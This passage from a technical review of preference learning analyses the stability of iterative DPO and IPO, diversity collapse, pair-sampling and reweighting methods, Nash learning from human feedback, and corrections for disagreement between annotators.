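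The paper derives a condition for this instability when the original reference policy and π₀ are both uniform. Let the majority in each pair be 1/2 + a. An even split between the three responses is then a fixed point of the process, but DPO moves away from it if

α² + 16a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

In each round, a small deviation from the even split rotates and grows or shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the left side. The condition for IPO is the same without the 16, because IPO's rewards are win rates and DPO's are on the scale of log-odds. Near a probability of one half, log-odds change four times as fast as the probability does.

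In the example, a is 1/6. With a fixed reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO becomes unstable once more than 26% of responses are on-policy, while IPO stays just within the stable range even at 100%. If the reference policy follows the current policy completely, any share of on-policy responses makes both methods unstable at every β. The proof covers only small deviations from the even split, so it shows that the policy moves away from that split but doesn't establish where it goes afterwards.

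### When the process settles

For IPO, the paper guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point, under any preferences, if

α + λ‖P − ½‖ / (2β) < 1.

Here ‖P − ½‖ is the spectral norm of the preference table after subtracting one half from every entry, meaning the largest factor by which the resulting table can stretch a vector. For the cycle above, it is 0.289. With α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the left side is 0.79, so IPO converges, in this case to the even split. Near that point, each round of IPO removes about 46% of the remaining deviation. DPO also returns to the even split from nearby, but removes only 8% per round.

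The paper's general guarantee for DPO is much weaker. It requires

α + λ / (β m² s) < 1,

where m is a lower bound on any response's share of the sampling distribution and s is at most 1/4, and less when the learned rewards are far apart. In the same example, the left side is at least 288, although the local calculation shows that DPO is stable there. Real responses have tiny individual probabilities, so this condition is practically impossible to meet. IPO's condition also becomes demanding when there are many responses. Without knowledge of the preferences, one must allow for a norm of up to (K − 1)/2 with K responses. For 1,000 responses, half of them on-policy, and a fixed reference policy, that means a β of about 125.

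The paper describes the norm as a measure of how strongly preferences can cause cycling, but the norm is also positive for perfectly ordered preferences. The condition ensures that the process converges, but the policy may still end close to collapse, with little variety in its responses.

### Simulations on HelpSteer

To test the theory on more realistic preferences, the researchers used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated single responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with at least four responses and, for each prompt, built a table of preference probabilities between four of the responses. To calculate the probability for each pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference between the two responses' ratings on that attribute.

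The resulting tables included 118 that contained a cycle and 4,924 that were strongly ordered. The researchers left out the other 2,455. These counts do not measure how common cycles are in human preferences, because nobody compared the responses. The cycles come from switching attributes between pairs, as do the cycles built from UltraFeedback. If the researchers had used the same attribute for all pairs in a table, every table would have followed Bradley-Terry exactly.

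They then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. On cyclic tables, IPO's oscillations grew with α and with λ/β, though by very different amounts from table to table. DPO's oscillations depended mainly on β and λ, and little on α. On strongly ordered tables, a higher α or a lower β reduced the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, almost to zero. In further runs on two of the tables, the researchers estimated each preference from only five simulated labels. The same patterns appeared, but DPO became erratic when updates were aggressive.

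In the simulations, the predicted behaviour also occurs outside the symmetric cycle used in the proof. The simulations do not measure how often it occurs in practice, where training for 3,000 rounds would be very unusual.

### Gains in real training

Experiments with language models mostly favour repeated rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) cites evidence that continuing DPO on a fixed dataset produces a worse policy than running another round on newly written and labelled responses. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on open-ended prompts, where a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table gives the mathematics models' accuracy on Math500 and the other models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o.

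| Who writes the responses | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| The starting model (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| The current model, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| The current model, updated every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Updating every 10 steps achieved most of the gain, so developers do not need fully online training. But the gain was specific to the task. The online model trained on open-ended prompts scored 35.0% on Math500, well below the starting model.

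*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. With a fixed sampling distribution, the error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, and stays large if the data cover good responses poorly. In on-policy training, the first batch moves the policy towards better responses, so the next batch covers them better. This argument assumes that the rounds can approach a fixed best policy, which may not exist if the preferences contain a cycle.

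In experiments like these, collapse is a more relevant risk than oscillation. Oscillation is unlikely because the program and the reward model each give every response a single score, so their labels cannot form a cycle.

### Losses of diversity

Repeated training makes models less varied. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, the entropy of its next-token predictions fell substantially with online and semi-online DPO. It also fell with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the effect is not specific to DPO. The fall was smaller on open-ended prompts. Entropy did not fall with offline DPO, but it was measured there on the starting model's responses, so the comparison may be misleading.

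In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for six rounds on mathematics problems. In each round, the previous round's model wrote all the responses and served as the reference policy (λ = 1 and α = 1). Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 2 to 4 points on the harder MATH set. It usually peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. The solutions became steadily more alike in wording and meaning. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed about the same, which suggests training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

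*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) likewise found, in three models, that accuracy levelled off or slightly declined after four or five rounds, while the diversity of solutions and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell. Iterative DPO also helped less when the model was rarely right to begin with. It added 8 points to Llama 2 7B's starting score of 65% on a commonsense test, but less than 1 point to its starting score of 6% on MATH.

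Better scores and less variety can therefore have the same cause. In the Bradley-Terry example, moving probability from B and C to A raises the average reward in every round, and a benchmark that scores one answer per prompt would show only the improvement. The lost variety matters when users want several different answers, or when annotators disagree about which answer is best. Real training also stops after a few rounds, when a policy may have gained much of the available reward without collapsing completely.

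The theory doesn't fully explain the losses in mathematics, though. If labels distinguish only right answers from wrong ones, all correct solutions have the same reward, and exact DPO leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Yet Qin and colleagues also saw less variety among correct solutions. Their setup probably contributed. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the model's most likely wording, and added a loss term that imitates the chosen responses, so each round could reinforce the most common solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found no benefit from such a term. Entropy still fell in their runs, but part of that fall may reflect fewer wrong answers.

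Qin and colleagues also tried adding responses from all earlier rounds, which is similar to lowering λ. With 50 samples per problem, a measure of how much the wording varied among correct solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.35 on GSM8K and from 0.61 to 0.64 on MATH. With 10 samples, it barely changed on either benchmark. This fits the theory's prediction that λ matters less for collapse than α and β do.

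### Errors that carry over

If each round uses the current policy as its reference, the policy's log-probabilities contain the sum of the rewards learned in every previous round, including their errors. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that noisy preferences can therefore carry over between rounds and make performance oscillate, even without a preference cycle. Independent errors partly cancel over many rounds, but a consistent bias grows as fast as the true reward. In the earlier example, one round with β = 0.1 turned a 56% preference for a feature into odds of about 11 to 1. A second round would raise them to about 124 to 1.

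Length is the clearest example in practice. *AIPO* (2024) reports that iterative DPO on a model's own responses made them longer and less informative. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that responses grew longer in their open-ended runs, and they attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

Training can reinforce a model's existing preferences without an outside judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. If that model is also the reference policy and training is exact, each round raises every response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, a response that starts with 60% of the combined probability of itself and one alternative reaches 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This improves the model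 if its most likely answers tend to be right, but it also makes its common mistakes more likely.

Although these results seem to favour a fixed reference policy, Lanchantin and colleagues found that using one can also fail. When they kept the reference policy fixed in online DPO on mathematics, response lengths collapsed and the reward on held-out problems fell. They suspect that a mixture of very short and very long responses caused this. The formula for repeated rounds cannot predict such a failure because it assumes exact training and leaves out the effects of shared weights.

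## Choosing pairs, reweighting data and changing the objective

AuxDPO and the length penalty each correct one known fault. For a more general remedy, developers can choose which pairs annotators see, change how much each label counts, or replace the objective that makes DPO sensitive to the choice of pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Some pairs teach DPO faster than others. Let d be the true reward difference for a pair and d̂ the implicit one. The gradient for that pair is proportional to σ(d) − σ(d̂), which for small errors is roughly σ′(d̂) · (d − d̂), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and 0.045 at a difference of 3, so DPO corrects the same error more than five times as slowly on the unequal pair. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/σ′ would even this out, and

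1/σ′(d) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d).

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) turns this identity into a sampling rule. For the term 2, the rule draws both responses in a pair uniformly. For the other two terms, it draws one response in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r), where r is the reward. Developers don't know the true reward, so the practical version, DPO-Mix-P, uses the implicit reward instead and updates it during training.

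After T steps, the largest error in any reward difference is provably at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with DPO-Mix-P. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response. If the gradients are slightly noisy, a version of the mixed sampler that rejects some very unequal pairs still reaches an error proportional to the noise.

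Uniform sampling over all texts would produce mostly gibberish, so the version for language models starts from the current policy. For some pairs, it draws both responses from that policy. For the others, it draws one response from a distribution shifted away from the reference policy and one from a distribution shifted towards it. Developers can approximate both shifted distributions by combining the current and reference policies' scores for each next token.

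In tests on two sets of prompts, a reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results. After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, the new sampler's win rate against the starting model was 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for pairs from the reference policy and 78.3% for pairs from the current policy. On Iterative-Prompt, the figures were 84.4%, 79.0% and 83.5%. Most of the gain over reference-policy pairs came from using on-policy data. The new sampler added a further 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where the standard deviation over three runs was 1.7.

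In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) use the same identity for a different purpose. They draw both responses from the current policy π in half of the pairs. In the other half, one response comes from an optimistic variant, proportional to π · exp(r̂), and the other from a conservative variant, proportional to π · exp(−r̂), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the exact form of this rule makes gradient descent on the DPO loss follow the direction that most increases the true objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, up to a second-order error. They also prove that the resulting labels give the most precise estimates of the weights that most affect that objective.

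The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF prompts with β = 0.1, using a reward model in place of annotators. The table gives results from the second round of iterative DPO and, in the last column, from online DPO. Generation cost is the number of model runs per pair, and a higher objective is better.

| Source of the two responses | Generation cost | Reward | KL | Objective | Objective, online |
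|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2 | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and reference policy | 2 | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | 3 | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and so with about 40% fewer labels. Each pair takes 50% more compute to generate, so total generation compute falls by only about 10%. The method is therefore most useful where labels are expensive, but the experiment used no human labels.

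PILAF cannot improve the first round, because the optimistic and conservative variants are identical to the current policy until it has moved away from the reference policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address that round. They generate many responses per prompt and choose which pairs to send to annotators before anyone has labelled anything. For a sampling design D, which gives each possible pair a probability, they minimise

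trace(I · Σ_D⁺).

The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's output depends on each direction in which the weights can change. Σ_D measures how much the chosen pairs differ along each direction, and the plus sign denotes an inverse restricted to the directions that comparisons can reveal. The trace is large when the policy depends heavily on directions along which the chosen pairs differ little.

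When the number of labels n is large enough, DPO's shortfall in the true objective is at most a constant times this trace divided by n. A matching lower bound holds for any method that estimates the policy from the same pairs. Both matrices depend on the unknown best policy, so in practice one computes them at the reference policy, which gives a nearly optimal design if the two policies are close.

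In simulations, the method's shortfall was 4 to 44% smaller than that of one earlier design method and 58 to 61% smaller than that of another. Choosing responses according to their probability under the reference policy performed poorly when that policy strongly favoured a few of them. For Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogue data, using the method to select 50 or 60% of the available pairs gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than selecting the same number arbitrarily. But arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the theory assumes the model can express the true reward.

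All three methods choose pairs without looking at the labels, so they don't distort the odds within a pair as filtering on labels can. But their guarantees cover training speed or the error from limited data, and assume a single true reward. If preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, a designed sampler changes the comparison frequencies and therefore the compromise that DPO reaches. In the example with one short answer and two long ones, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a model trained with DPO gives the short answer, the majority's favourite, 19% of the time under uniform sampling and 6% under DPO-Mix-P.

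### Reweighting pairs that are already labelled

Developers who cannot collect new labels can change how much each existing label counts. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides the loss on each pair by the probability that the pair entered the data, so rare pairs count for more relative to common ones.

In the example, suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the sampling distribution, and the developer wants the result that equal shares would give. The table shows the weights for 1,000 comparisons between different responses, scaled to keep the total at 1,000.

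| Pair | Comparisons | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 692 | 0.48 | 333 |
| 1 and 3 | 154 | 2.17 | 333 |
| 2 and 3 | 154 | 2.17 | 333 |

With unlimited labels and β = 0.1, reweighting the data lowers the DPO-trained model's probability of writing the short answer from 92% to 19%, exactly as a change in sampling would.

The weights also increase variance, because a few labels now have much of the total weight. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 620, so the 1,000 weighted labels are roughly as informative as 620 equally weighted ones. If response 3 made up only 1% of the sampling distribution, the effective sample size would be below 90. If response 3 never appeared, reweighting could not make up for the missing comparisons.

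The method requires the sampling probabilities, which are often unknown. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) estimate them for an online wine retailer, where shoppers reveal preferences only between wines they have seen. They assume that the chance of observing a comparison is the product of a separate chance for each item, which they predict from the item's features. The weighted model recommended wines better than a popularity ranking did, especially wines the customer had not bought before.

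A language model rarely writes the same text twice, whereas shoppers see the same wines repeatedly. Even when developers can compute a response's probability, weights based on it would be unusable because a handful of pairs would determine the result. In the data that Yang and colleagues examined, the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair commonly differed by about 47, which means one response was more than 10^20 times as likely as the other. Developers would instead have to weight broad kinds of response, such as short and long answers, and estimate how often each kind appears.

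Inverse-probability weights can also correct for a filter that depends on the label. If developers kept labels for A twice as often as labels for B, halving the weight of each label for A restores the true odds. This correction is useful even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. It fails if the filter removed every label for one of the two responses, and it doesn't correct for annotators who favour the wrong feature.

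Procaccia and colleagues use weights to deal with near-duplicate responses. They represent each response as a point in a feature space. A response's weight is the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate their weighting with a unit square and responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-copies have weights of 0.395 and 0.025, which together are close to the single response's original weight. They prove that the resulting rewards are robust to approximate clones. The rewards rank responses by a weighted average win rate, in which near-copies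 of one opponent no longer count as several opponents.

The proof assumes that every pair has been compared many times. For real data, they suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group takes part in many comparisons. The method also needs a measure of similarity and a definition of the space of possible responses. In their experiment on descriptions of Paris, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and took the space to be a high-dimensional cube. Other choices gave similar results in this experiment.

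A ranking that doesn't change when copies of an answer are added can still be wrong. In the example, clone weights would cancel the effect of adding two paraphrases and put the correct long answer first again, even though a majority prefers the short one. The weights preserve only the ranking under one particular distribution of opponents.

Every reweighting method requires such a target distribution. A developer might weight all distinct kinds of answer equally, or in proportion to how often a deployed model would write them, or in proportion to how often people would. In the example, this choice decides whether the short answer ranks first. No amount of preference data can settle which target is right, because that depends on a value judgement about how much a win over each kind of answer should count as evidence of quality. Developers who use the data unweighted also make this judgement,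 by accepting whatever mix of competing answers they happened to collect.

### Letting the opponent be part of the solution

A method can drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and still depend on which opponents a response is compared with. IPO, for example, rewards a response for its chance of beating a fixed opponent. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), that opponent is the policy that generated the data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reference policy instead, which is correct only if that policy generated the data. IPO can use any set of preference probabilities, but it needs a distribution over opponents to average each response's win probabilities into one score.

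In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) avoid a fixed opponent. They first train a *preference model*, which reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a random annotator prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any other policy. This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to win the comparison. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by switching policies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

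Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.9, 2 to 3 with probability 0.6, and 3 to 1 with probability 0.7. The margins over one half are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. No single response can be the solution, since another one beats it. In equilibrium, every response must win exactly half of its comparisons with the policy, or the opponent would switch to a better one. For response 1, this means

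0.4 · π(2) = 0.2 · π(3),

and for response 2 it means 0.4 · π(1) = 0.1 · π(3). Together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, these equations give 14%, 29% and 57%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

With uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO would instead generate responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 80%, 0.1% and 20%. It favors response 1 because that response has the highest average win rate. A policy that always generated response 3 would beat this one in 66% of comparisons.

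The equilibrium also changes less abruptly when the mix of annotators shifts slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that only maximises the fitted reward always produces the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another. The equilibrium stays close to an even split among the responses.

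When both players have a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it in small steps of size η.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy to make an opponent: m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each response's chance of beating a response drawn from m.
3. Set the next policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

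After T steps with a suitable, shrinking η, the KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)), even if preferences form a cycle. Some methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, so developers would have to store those policies. But the bound is loose for common settings. With β = 0.1, it guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps.

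Nash-MD resembles repeated rounds of IPO, which can go around a cycle forever when each round makes a large update. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) recounts a proof that minimising the IPO loss on online data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. By IPO's formula, if the policy supplies its own opponents and the reference policy stays fixed, a policy that IPO leaves unchanged satisfies the condition for the penalised equilibrium. In the example of short and long answers, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy produces the three responses 63%, 30% and 7% of the time, whatever distribution the original pairs came from.

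This independence relies on the preference model, which predicts each pair separately and so can fit every preference probability at once. With unlimited labels, a pair's frequency then makes no difference. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a limited network or dataset brings some of the dependence back, since predictions will be worse for rare pairs. The added flexibility may also reduce accuracy, since single scores usually predicted sparse results better than separate win rates in the game data that Tang and colleagues studied.

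A preference model need not run once for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a vector v and sets the score of response i against response j to

s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ R vⱼ,

where R is a fixed matrix chosen so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. The network reads each response once, and combining the vectors is cheap. In two dimensions, with vectors of equal length, the score is proportional to the sine of the angle from j to i. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, and with a suitable length each response beats the next with probability 2/3. Vectors of the form (1, r) give the score rᵢ − rⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that vectors with 2k dimensions can reproduce any pattern of scores among k responses. That flexibility makes a fit possible but doesn't reveal the preference probability of a pair that nobody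 compared.

Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries of forum posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They trained policies against different blends of the current policy and the starting model, including each alone. The best policy, trained with a 12.5% weight on the starting model, won 60% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF and 59% with a self-play policy, trained only against itself. A policy trained only against the starting model won 15% of comparisons with the RLHF model. It also beat the starting model less often than the self-play policy did, 94% compared with 98%, even though beating the starting model was its objective. Imperfect training or errors in the preference model must therefore explain part of its weakness. Munos and colleagues warn that the results do not show Nash learning to be better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models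 and the researchers had not tuned each method's settings.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has a stronger worst-case guarantee than DPO for average utility, but it still ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the earlier example of summaries, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces the medium one, which has the lowest average reward. The preference model also learns any bias in the labels.

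### Using several labels from each annotator

Anonymous labels are not enough to recover average reward, but knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues propose two changes to DPO, one of which requires much more of this information than the other.

The first needs only two labels from each annotator. Suppose half of the annotators have a reward difference of 1.5 in favour of A and the other half have a difference of −0.5, so the average is 0.5. They prefer A with probabilities of 82% and 38%, which pool to 60%, and DPO learns a difference of 0.40. The disagreement flattens the pooled preference, and a second-order approximation shows by how much:

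pooled preference ≈ σ(average difference) + ½ σ″(average difference) × (variance of the difference across annotators).

Estimating the variance requires knowing which choices came from the same annotator, so anonymous labels are not enough. If everyone had the same 60% preference for A, a person asked twice would choose A both times 36% of the time. With the two kinds of annotator, this happens 41% of the time. The two choices can be on different pairs, because a network can learn from many annotators how choices on different pairs are correlated and then predict the result of asking about one pair twice. Putting the estimated variance into the formula raises the learned difference in this example from 0.40 to about 0.50.

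The approximation gets worse as disagreement grows. Shirali and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three groups. Ordinary DPO favoured compromises between the groups' favourite responses, and the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward. A correction stronger than the theory prescribes worked even better. They did not test this version on a language model.

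The second change, described earlier, is to train only on pairs that every group labels the same way. It also multiplies the implicit reward difference in the DPO loss by the number of groups, which makes the loss *consistent*, meaning it finds the best policy for average reward as the amount of data grows without limit. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, applying the same idea to a separate reward model raised its agreement with average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, a gain similar to DPO's.

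Using only pairs on which all groups agree requires many labels. If every group prefers A with probability 60%, three groups agree on 28% of pairs, but ten groups agree on only 0.6%. With ten groups, each usable pair would require about 1,600 labels. With more than three groups, developers must therefore give up consistency, efficient use of the labels, or training the policy directly on the original preferences.

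Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group of annotators, averaging the rewards, relabeling the pairs with the averaged reward and then running DPO. This uses every label, and it removes the dependence on how the pairs were sampled if the new labels follow Bradley-Terry with the averaged reward. If the response with the higher average reward were always labeled as preferred, DPO would have no finite optimum. The procedure requires training and storing a model for each group, enough data from the smallest group, and a way to tell which group each annotator belongs to.
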